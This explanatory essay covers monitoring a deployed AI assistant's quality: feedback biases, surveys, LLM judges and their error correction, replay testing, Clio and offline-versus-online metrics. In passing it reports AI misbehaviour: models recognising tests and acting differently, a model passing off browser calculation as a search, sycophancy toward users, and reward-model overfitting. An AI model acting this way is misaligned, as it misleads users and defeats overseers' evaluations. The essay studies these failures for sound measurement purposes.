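Suppose the assistant sends a million replies, of which 5% are bad. Users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the bad replies and a thumbs-up to 0.5% of the good ones. That makes 1,000 thumbs-down and 4,750 thumbs-up, so 17% of the ratings are negative, although only 5% of the replies were bad.

Suppose a designer makes the thumbs-up button larger and twice as many satisfied users press it. The negative share falls below 10%, even though the quality of the replies hasn't changed. The last column of this table shows the result if the number of bad replies also doubles.

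| | Old layout | New layout | New layout, twice as many bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 4,750 | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Negative share of ratings | 17.4% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| Thumbs-down per million replies | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

From the first column to the last, the negative share rises by less than a percentage point while the failures double. This happens because the share depends on how many replies are bad, how often users mark bad replies, and how often they mark good ones. The bank wants to know the first, but the ratings alone can't separate it from the other two.

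### Reaching the people who don't answer

The easiest remedy is to divide thumbs-down ratings by all replies instead of by all ratings, as in the last row of the table. This rate stays the same when only the thumbs-up button changes, and it doubles when failures double. It would still mislead if the new layout also made people press thumbs-down more often. The bank can check for this by running an A/B test that changes only the layout.

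Fixed denominators make it easier to compare one week with another, but they don't measure how many replies are bad. To estimate that, the bank can ask a random sample of customers directly. Suppose it asks 10,000 people whether the assistant gave them a bad reply, and 500 of them actually got one. If 30% of those 500 answer, along with 15% of the rest, the bank receives 1,575 answers, and 150 of them (9.5%) report a bad reply. This is closer to the true 5% than the ratings were, but still nearly double it.

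The bank can correct most of the remaining error by phoning a random 500 of the 8,425 customers who didn't respond and paying them for their time. If about 4.2% of them report a bad reply, the bank can assume the same rate for all 8,425, which gives about 350 bad replies. Adding the 150 from the first round makes 500 bad replies out of 10,000, or 5%. This works only if nearly all the customers in the sample answer, because otherwise the bank has the same nonresponse problem in a smaller group.

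Weighting is another common remedy. If fee questions make up 20% of the assistant's chats but 50% of the survey answers, they count too much in the survey average. Suppose 12% of the answers about fees report a bad reply, compared with 2% of the others. The raw average is 7%, but weighting each group by its share of the chats lowers it to 4%. Weighting corrects only for things the bank has on record, such as the topic, the customer's age or the type of phone. If, within each group, unhappy customers are more likely to answer, the weighted figure will still be too high.

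### Four biases in Meta's reaction data

Even a complete record of users' reactions would need careful reading. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether users of Meta's social chatbots would respond to a reply by continuing the conversation, sending a "love" emoji, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or writing a comment. They hoped to use these predictions to train better chatbots, and the chatbots they released raised engagement in most of Meta's A/B tests. But the researchers found four biases that made the predictions unsuitable as a direct training target.

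- **Delayed feedback.** Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. The model therefore learned to favour long answers over questions. At the bank, an assistant that asks which card a customer means would get no credit for it, although the question may have prevented a mistake.
- **Ratings at the end.** Users tended to give a thumbs-up as a conversation closed, when thanks and flattery are common. A model trained on those ratings can learn that flattery earns approval.
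- **Ratios that differ by use.** The balance of positive and negative reactions varied a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- **Carry-over from earlier turns.** The predictions relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed. A poor reply in a cheerful conversation could therefore score better than a good one in an angry conversation.

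The evidence comes from what Nie and colleagues call a small-scale study, and they give no figures for the size of each bias. Meta's product is unusual because people use it for companionship and entertainment. But the mechanisms behind the biases don't depend on that kind of use, and they affect dashboards as well as training. Suppose 5% of ratings on balance enquiries are negative and 30% on disputes. If disputes grow from 20% to 40% of the ratings, the overall negative share rises from 10% to 15% without any change in the assistant. The bank should report each topic separately, and rate the whole conversation as well as its last reply.

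Meta responded by giving most of the weight to trained annotators' preferences. It kept two of the predictions, whether the user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up, as additional scores for choosing training examples.

### Whether complaints point to real faults

If users' complaints in conversation identify real faults, a model that sees the complaint should be able to write a better answer. Two research teams tested this and reached different conclusions.

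Liu and colleagues took conversations in which the user was dissatisfied with an answer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite that answer twice, once from the user's question alone and once from the question, the original answer and the complaint. They then compared the two rewrites using a reward model, which is trained to score answers. In one set of conversations, the reward model scored the rewrite based on the complaint higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it did not.

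The team also trained two small models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, the models trained on the complaint-based rewrites did better in three of four comparisons and about the same in the fourth. On the longer and harder questions of WildBench, the same models did worse in all four, and in the worst case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's instructions are clear and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. They also found that users sometimes praised a chatbot for going along with a harmful request, so praise was no safer as training data.

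Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the complaints were useful and that the graders had failed to detect this. They collected 1,000 real complaints, excluding those that reflected one person's taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. Their large model fixed the fault in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and 89% when shown it. Their small model went from 26% to 53%. For the cases in which only the version written with the complaint fixed the fault, they gave both versions to an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

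These figures are less reliable than they look because another language model decided whether each fault was fixed, by checking whether the new answer dealt with the complaint. This method favours the version written with the complaint in view, and it would count following a mistaken complaint as a fix. When people checked 63 of these decisions, kappa was only 0.24, which appears to measure their agreement with the model. A low kappa is partly expected when most answers pass, as in the example of the rare category, and some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been correct. Even so, Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this automated measure an approximation.

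Their planted errors are better evidence, because the researchers knew what each fault was and kappa was 0.81. The judge still preferred the corrected answer in only 55% of the 205 cases where the large model had needed the comment to fix the error. For the small model's answers, the figure was 81%, probably because those errors were easier for a strong judge to detect. Revisions made without feedback more often changed tone or formatting and less often changed the content, so the judge may have favored polish.

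The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues also relied on automated graders, and the fall from 48% to 19% when the reward model wasn't given the complaint is consistent with graders missing faults that nobody points out. But this can't explain all their results, because the complaint-based rewrite didn't win even when the complaint was included. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions of single answers, so they haven't shown that training on complaints works. For monitoring, the evidence supports using complaints to find faults. A language model that grades the conversation afterwards should be given both the complaint and the bank's current rules.

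### Users' estimates of their own gains

Users can often report accurately what happened to them, but they can misjudge what would have happened without the AI system. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial run by METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

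The developers' recorded times were also self-reports, but they described how long a task had just taken, whereas the 20% estimate required imagining the same work without AI. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust conclusion than that AI slows developers down. That was sensible, because the slowdown applied to experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025.

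In a follow-up, METR (2026) tried to measure the effect of newer tools, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR also considered the result unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part at all. Lowering the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers expected AI to help most on the missing tasks, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one.

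Random assignment did not prevent this selection problem, because participants chose what to submit before the assignment took place. METR learned of the problem by asking them, so in this case self-reports revealed a flaw in the measurement. An operator that runs an A/B test on volunteers should likewise ask them what they chose not to submit.

METR's later survey is harder to interpret. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and nobody measured what the respondents produced. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group it examined. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold change in two or more answers. It could see public results from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

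For the bank, this makes "Did you have to phone us afterwards?" a better question than "How much time did the assistant save you?" To answer the first, the customer only has to remember an event, and the bank can check many of the answers in its own call records.

### Bad experiences on Instagram

User surveys can reveal harm that an operator's technical counts make look rare. In 2021 Meta ran an internal survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, that asked Instagram users about things they had seen or suffered in the previous seven days. In its public reports, by contrast, Meta counted content that its classifiers and reviewers identified as breaking its written rules.

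A group of US states compared Meta's reported figures with a survey of Instagram users in a lawsuit they filed against the company in October 2023. Meta had reported that between 0.05% and 0.06% of views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021 were of content that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. In the survey, 28.3% of users said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram within a week, and 8.1% said they had been the target of it.

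Part of this gap arises because one figure measures the share of views and the other the share of users. If 0.05% of views show bullying and those views are spread evenly, a person who sees about 670 posts and comments in a week has a 28% chance of seeing bullying at least once. Both figures could therefore be right even under the same definition of bullying. But the definitions differed, because users decided for themselves what counted as bullying. Users may also have misremembered what they saw that week.

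Unwanted sexual advances are a clearer example of what a count of rule-breaking content can miss. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, told the US Senate in November 2023 that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had reported receiving them within a week. A message that compliments a teenager may break no rule when a classifier evaluates it in isolation. Whether it is unwanted depends on who sent it and how the recipient feels, so the recipient is the best person to ask.

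The bank could make the same mistake by measuring errors only as a share of replies, which can make the problem look small. If 0.5% of its assistant's replies are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, a customer who reads 40 replies in a year has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The bank should therefore also report the share of customers affected.

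## Running technical evaluations on live traffic

An operator has to keep measuring an error rate such as the bank's 0.5% after release, because the software, the bank's rules and customers' questions keep changing. The bank can rerun a fixed set of test questions on the production system, score a random sample of real conversations, compare an old and a new version on the same inputs, and test whether the inputs have drifted.

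### Fixed test suites and how they age

Anthropic's guide separates two kinds of test suite. A capability suite contains tasks that the system still often fails, so it can show improvement. A regression suite contains tasks that the system already handles, so the system should pass nearly all of them, and a drop in the score suggests that something has broken. Tasks move from the first suite to the second once the system passes them reliably. The guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and including cases where the system should not act. If the bank tests only whether its assistant grants the refunds it should, the assistant may end up granting every refund request.

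The evaluation suite should run on the servers that customers use. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company then decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Testing the same model on other servers might have missed these bugs.

Because the questions stay the same, a clear fall in the score usually points to a change in the system. But the suite can't find failures on questions it doesn't include, and its answers go out of date. If the bank moves its deadline from 6 p.m. to 8 p.m., an old answer key will fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. Suites also saturate, which means scores get too close to the maximum to separate good versions from better ones. Anthropic's guide reports that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real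 software faults, rose from 40% to over 80% in a year. *AI Evals*, a guide based on courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, warns that a system passing every test is probably not facing hard enough ones, and that a 70% pass rate may be more informative. That advice suits a capability suite, but a 70% score on a regression suite would be alarming.

Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of the items in traditional evaluations as tests, but 5.4% of real conversations. The bank should therefore keep adding questions from recent conversations, while retaining a core of old ones so that it can compare scores over time.

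### Sampling real conversations

A random sample includes whatever customers ask, such as questions about the new student account. It also lets the bank estimate how often the live system fails. If reviewers read 400 random conversations and find a fault in about 2.6% of them, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. But a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has only a 4% chance of appearing in that sample.

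The bank must decide whether to sample conversations or single replies. Sampling replies gives more weight to long conversations, which often involve customers who are stuck. Reviewers can also read extra conversations that led to complaints or ran unusually long. These help find faults, but including them in the estimated failure rate would inflate it.

*AI Evals* advises reviewers to write free-form notes before making a checklist, because people with a checklist tend to overlook anything that isn't on it. Someone who knows the product should read at least 30 conversations without help from AI. Reviewers then continue to about 100, or more if they are still finding new kinds of failure.

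### Replaying conversations with a new version

Before the bank releases a new prompt, it can run the old and new versions on last week's questions and grade both sets of answers. Using the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question is hard for both versions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that such paired comparisons were generally more efficient on six machine translation datasets.

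OpenAI tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations and remove everything that came after them.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
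4. Fix the graders' instructions and estimate how often each kind will occur.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least that factor in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

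For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, did nearly as well as replay. Replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. The team made its predictions without seeing the results, but it updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, so the predictions were not strictly forecasts.

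The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, rather than to changes in what users asked. The bank should therefore rerun the old version too, instead of reusing its stored answers, so that flaws in the replay affect both versions.

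A replay must not actually refund fees or freeze cards, so it needs simulated tools. For coding agents, OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools, with access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls. A model did little better than chance at telling the simulated sessions from real ones.

Replaying a single reply can't show how the customer would have responded to it. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Old conversations may not resemble the ones a new feature will attract.

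### Testing the inputs for drift

To test for drift, the bank can sort each week's questions by topic and compare the shares with those of an ordinary period. Suppose overdraft questions rise from 20% to 23% between two weeks with 10,000 chats each. That difference is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the cause may just be that payday is near. With this much data, even trivial changes become statistically significant, so the bank should also look at the size of the changes and at what customers are asking.

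Sorting questions into fixed topics can miss a new kind of question. Another test is to train a classifier to distinguish this month's questions from last month's, then measure its accuracy on questions it wasn't trained on, with equal numbers from each month. Accuracy near 50% means the test detected no difference. If accuracy reaches 70%, reading the questions the classifier most confidently assigns to this month will show what is new.

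Drift tests take little work because they don't need correct answers, but that also means they can't show whether the assistant handles the new questions well. They also miss changes in what counts as a correct answer. If the bank changes its deadline and customers keep asking about it in the same words, the inputs will look the same as before.

### Building an LLM judge for one failure

People can read a few hundred conversations a week, but an LLM judge can grade all of them. *AI Evals* recommends checking with ordinary code wherever a fixed rule can decide, and using a judge for failures that need judgement. The procedure for the bank would be:

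1. Define one failure as a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the assistant give a misleading account of when a fee applies?"
2. Have experts label 100 to 200 conversations, with plenty of examples of both answers.
3. Put 10% to 20% of them in the judge's instructions as examples, use 40% to 45% to improve the instructions, and set the rest aside.
4. Run the finished judge on the conversations set aside. Sensitivity is the share of faulty conversations it flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones it passes.
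5. Measure both again with new labels after every change to the assistant's model. After a change to the judge, rerun it on the existing labels.

The conversations in step 4 must not be ones used to tune the judge, or the judge will look more accurate than it is. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with housing data that reusing training data made confidence intervals too narrow. The judge also needs the bank's current rules and any complaint from the customer.

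An ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore shows why the definition in step 1 matters. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a judge that scored the assistant on intent, brand voice and personalisation but had no category for orders that went wrong. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or order confirmation, and 113 of those conversations lost marks for brand voice.

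Human reviewers found 23 defects in one batch of 100 conversations, and the system's automatic pass-or-fail check flagged none of them. Zhang and colleagues call this a recall of 0% for the language-model judge, but the check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and ignored the judge's scores. The figure therefore provides little evidence of how well a language model can spot such defects. The conversations also came from a program that generated scenarios, not from real customers.

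Step 5 matters because a judge can mark one model's answers much more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models whose true scores on biology questions differed by 4.8 percentage points. Correcting both scores with the same judge error rates made the better model appear 33 points worse, with a confidence interval for the difference entirely below zero. This is an extreme case, because the judge was barely better than guessing on the better model's answers. But on mathematics questions, where the judge did better and the models were almost equal, the same correction still produced a false gap of 8.9 points.

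### Correcting for the judge's errors

The share of conversations that a judge flags is not the share with a fault. Flags come from faulty conversations that the judge catches and sound ones that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

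Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the bank's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and flags 5% of conversations. The true rate is then (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.77, or about 2.6%. For 10,000 conversations, the numbers are:

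| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 208 | 292 | 500 |
| Passed | 52 | 9,448 | 9,500 |
| Total | 260 | 9,740 | 10,000 |

The judge wrongly flags only 3% of sound conversations, but there are so many of them that only 42% of its flags are right. The flagged rate also understates changes in the true rate of faulty conversations. If the flagged rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the true rate rises by a factor of 3.5, from 2.6% to 9.1%.

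The corrected figure is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the judge's specificity were really 0.95, the same 5% of flags would mean no faults at all. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this uncertainty. When the judge has scored a very large number of conversations, it simplifies to:

variance ≈ [(1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ m₀ + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ m₁] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

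Here r is the true rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty conversations that experts labelled. *AI Evals* recommends roughly 50 of each for the final test, which would give the bank an estimate of 2.6%, plus or minus 6 percentage points. Those labels are enough to tell a good judge from a bad one, but too few to measure a rare fault. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 2,000 labelled sound conversations.

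Experts could reach the same margin by labelling 1,000 random conversations and ignoring the judge. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels used directly. The correction is more worthwhile when the bank can reuse its labels for many weeks, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

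*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows how to report the uncertainty. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar, after checking it on 164 labelled pairs. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers then redrew both the papers and these error rates at random 10,000 times, recalculating the corrected figure each time to obtain a confidence interval. This method assumes that the error rates were the same for all 65,704 pairs in the full analysis.

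### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of choosing between many judge scores and a few human labels, the bank can combine them in one estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's average on a large set of conversations, then subtract its average error on a small set that people have also labelled:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the labelled set − experts' rate on the labelled set)

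Suppose the judge flags 5% of 100,000 conversations. Experts and the judge then both assess another 1,000, chosen at random. The experts find 28 faulty, and the judge flags 52. The judge therefore overstates the fault rate by 2.4 percentage points on this labelled set (5.2% − 2.8%), so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 is 5.0% − 2.4% = 2.6%.

A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. The remedy is to give the judge a weight:

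estimate = experts' rate + weight × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled set)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's flags follow the experts' labels, and the bank can estimate it from the labelled set. Here it is about 0.41. If 22 of the judge's 52 flags on the labelled set were right, the results are:

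| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expert labels alone | 2.8% | ± 1.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 1 | 2.6% | ± 1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, weight 0.41 | 2.7% | ± 0.8 points |

If the bank uses the best weight and has a very large set of judge scores, the share of labels it saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge and the experts. Gao and colleagues derive this rule for comparing two systems by the differences between their scores, but it also holds for a single rate. The correlation in the example is 0.56, so the bank could get the same precision with about 31% fewer labels.

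Prediction-powered inference needs labelled conversations from the same period as the rest. Suppose the true rate rises to 10% and the judge's error rates stay the same, so it flags 10.7%. Subtracting last month's error of 2.4 points would give 8.3%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct 10%. Lee and colleagues found the same difference in simulations. The bank should therefore use prediction-powered inference when it can label a fresh random sample, and the correction when it has to reuse old labels. After the model changes, it needs new labels for either method.

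### Clio and the study of personal guidance

A judge checks for failures that somebody has already defined. An operator can group conversations by content to find out what people use an assistant for and where unexpected problems may lie. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to do this without staff reading the conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups summaries with similar meanings. A model then names and describes each group, and arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can explore.

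To protect privacy, Anthropic instructs the model to leave private details out of both the conversation summaries and the group descriptions. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any descriptions that still contain private information. The researchers found no private information in the final groups when they checked a run on 5,000 conversations.

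In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the correct broad category. Accuracy is probably lower on real conversations, which are messier. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to check its other monitoring tools and found, for example, that safety classifiers had flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

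Grouping conversations by topic doesn't by itself reveal wrong answers. At the bank, answers giving the midnight deadline would probably fall into a large group about overdraft fees, alongside many correct answers. But if a judge also scores each conversation, the bank can see which topics have the most faults.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a similar approach to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. Researchers randomly sampled a million conversations, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their personal life. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these. That average hid higher rates on some topics, including 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Sycophancy was also more common when users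 pushed back against Claude's answer (18%) than when they didn't (9%).

Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples for new models. It then had the new models continue conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models.

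The 2026 post doesn't report the grader's sensitivity or specificity. If its sensitivity on relationship conversations were 0.80 and its specificity 0.85, perhaps because it labeled some sympathy as flattery, the true rate of sycophancy in those conversations would be about 15% instead of 25%. The evidence that sycophancy varies by subject is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages.

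### What privacy costs the investigator

The most direct drawback is that researchers can't check the grader on a random sample of the conversations it graded. Anthropic hand-checked a small number of its grades, using conversations users had shared through the feedback button. People who volunteer feedback may differ from other users, and the grader's error rates may be different on their conversations.

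Rare problems are also easy to miss, because tools like Clio can leave out small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. With that minimum, the results would leave out a separate group of 30 customers who had received the same wrong deadline. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss a single case of extreme misuse, and that finding no sign of a behaviour doesn't prove its absence.

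Evaluations on live traffic don't cover every conversation. Clio's general studies exclude business customers, and OpenAI's replay experiment excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed their data to be used to improve models. The results may not apply to the excluded users and conversations.

Anthropic relaxes some privacy protections when it investigates abuse. It keeps small groups of conversations in the results, skips the final privacy check and can trace results to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff can see those results. A bank could likewise let a small team read conversations linked to a suspected fault. It could also ask a random sample of customers for permission to review their conversations, which would give it a more representative set of labels than complaints alone.

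## How well benchmark scores predict results for users and businesses

A new prompt might raise the bank's score on its own test questions from 80% to 86%, but the bank still has to find out whether fewer customers will contact it again about the same problem. Companies that run search and recommendation systems faced this question long before language models, and some have published comparisons of test scores with results in actual use.

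### Booking.com's review of its models

In *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez reviewed about 150 models at the travel site Booking.com. For some, they compared a new version with one that had already proved its value in an A/B test. They measured how much the new version improved predictions on stored data, then how much it changed a business figure, such as the share of visitors who book. Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a summary of the review, gives a correlation of −0.1 between the two gains, based on 23 models. A correlation of 1 would mean the gains rose exactly in step, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

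With 23 comparisons, a standard approximation gives a 90% confidence interval of about −0.44 to 0.26. The data are therefore evidence against a strong positive link but are compatible with a weak one. They cover only refinements to models that already worked. Booking.com's machine-learning projects as a whole tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects.

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez suggest several reasons why better benchmark scores may not improve business results. One is that a product may have little left to gain from better predictions. At the bank, if wrong answers cause a tenth of repeat contacts, even a perfect assistant would lower the repeat rate only from 13% to 11.7%.

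Two good models also agree most of the time, so few users see any difference. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a Japanese slide deck on the review, describes a model that is right 80% of the time. If a new model corrects half of the errors but makes new ones in 5% of cases, accuracy rises to 85%, yet the two models differ in only about 15% of cases. Booking.com therefore limits A/B tests comparing models to the users for whom the models disagree. As the models improve, that group shrinks and real gains become harder to detect.

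A model can also become better at predicting the wrong thing. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one the user was viewing. Users clicked on them, presumably to compare, but the choices seem to have overwhelmed them, and bookings fell. Very accurate predictions can unsettle users too, which the review calls the uncanny valley effect.

Accuracy scores leave out speed as well. When Booking.com deliberately increased its response time by about 30%, its booking rate fell by about 0.5%. A more accurate model that takes longer to respond could therefore reduce sales.

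### Product searches at Amazon and OTTO

*Recommender Systems* (2023), an introduction to the field, still listed the weak or missing correlation between offline and online results as an open challenge. Amazon reported much closer agreement between the two the same year. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of models that rank products in search results. They mixed each pair's results into one list and counted what customers bought to find out which model led to more purchases. They also ran the models on about two million recent queries and scored the results with 36 offline measures.

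For the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference in purchases, the best measures matched the winner 97% of the time (95% confidence interval 92% to 99%). These measures credited a model for showing the products customers had bought after that particular search. Measures based on a product's general probability of purchase after similar searches were right only 66% to 78% of the time. Both kinds use purchase data, so a team could easily have assumed they were interchangeable.

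Amazon's result is consistent with Booking.com's. Wang and colleagues checked only which model was better, not by how much, and their best offline measures counted almost the same event as the business metric. Many of Booking.com's models predict something less closely tied to a sale, such as whether a visitor is planning a family trip. Amazon's method also misses some improvements, because customers can buy only the products they see. If the old search results left out a better product, the offline measures don't reward a model for finding it.

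In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) also found offline measures that aligned with clicks, purchases after a click and units sold at the online shop OTTO. They used one model to serve several test groups, each with a different set of offline scores, so they could vary the scores within one experiment instead of waiting for a series of releases.

### Meta's social chatbots and version 12

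In a March 2026 paper, Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots. Meta developed the first seven mainly with offline tests and released the other eight to the public. It ran a seven-day A/B test of each release, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The team measured engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the chatbots, and engagement depth, which is the average amount of use among those who used them at all. Seven of the eight released versions raised these figures compared with the version in use, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

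General benchmarks would have predicted these results poorly. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored lower than the Llama model Meta had started from, with 50.5% against 68.0% on a mathematics benchmark and 66.6% against 86.0% on a programming benchmark. Meta used these kinds of benchmarks mainly to check that the chatbots could still answer factual and practical questions.

To choose versions, Meta relied more on reward models trained on annotators' preferences. A new version's win rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores its reply higher than the old version's, so 50% means neither version is better by this measure. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65% on user traffic.

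Version 12's win rate on user traffic rose to 70.7%, which looked like an unusually large improvement. But on traffic from Meta's internal testing, its win rate fell to 43.7%, meaning the reward model more often scored the old version higher. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed (up 0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly, including kinds that the reward model could not score reliably. The gap between the two win rates was a sign that the improvement did not carry over to other conversations. The team then set a limit of 65% on win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

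Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement grew again. The evidence for the exact figure is weak, because a single failure can't show whether problems start at 65% or at 70%. Meta also changed its training data and annotation guidelines after version 12, partly to reduce emoji use.

Reward models also go out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of live-chat comparisons from the latest batch it had trained on. On the next three batches it agreed on 50.0% to 51.3%, about the same as guessing. A bank that tuned an LLM judge on last year's conversations could have the same problem.

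All of these A/B tests used engagement as the outcome, so they don't show that users were better off. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot for longer without benefiting from it.

### Predicting Meta's experiments before they ran

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), by another team at Meta, tested whether an offline score could predict A/B results for an AI assistant. The team trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would return within six hours of a conversation. They ran each new version of the assistant on the same 4,832 examples and averaged the classifier's scores. They then converted differences in these averages into expected changes in engagement over seven days, using a calibration rule they had fixed before the experiments that served as their main test.

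A prediction counted as correct only if it and the A/B result both differed clearly from zero in the same direction. Precision is the share of predicted changes that were correct, and recall is the share of significant changes that the method predicted. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × correct predictions ÷ (predicted changes + significant changes)

A score that worked well on past experiments can fail on later ones. The classifier's raw score reached an F1 of 75.8% on an early set of 286 comparisons, some of which had been used in development. On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, its F1 was 34.3% and it predicted the wrong direction 31 times. The calibrated score reached an F1 of 81.1% on the same 113 comparisons and never predicted the wrong direction.

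The evidence for the calibrated score is promising, but the 113 comparisons came from only eight experiments, some of which shared a group of users. Li and colleagues made every prediction before the relevant experiment, but they didn't fix their analysis plan in advance. The predictions were also less accurate for versions in the same capability tier than for versions in different tiers, and an operator probably needs the most help with versions in the same tier. The team recommends using the score to decide which versions to test first, and still relies on A/B tests for release decisions.

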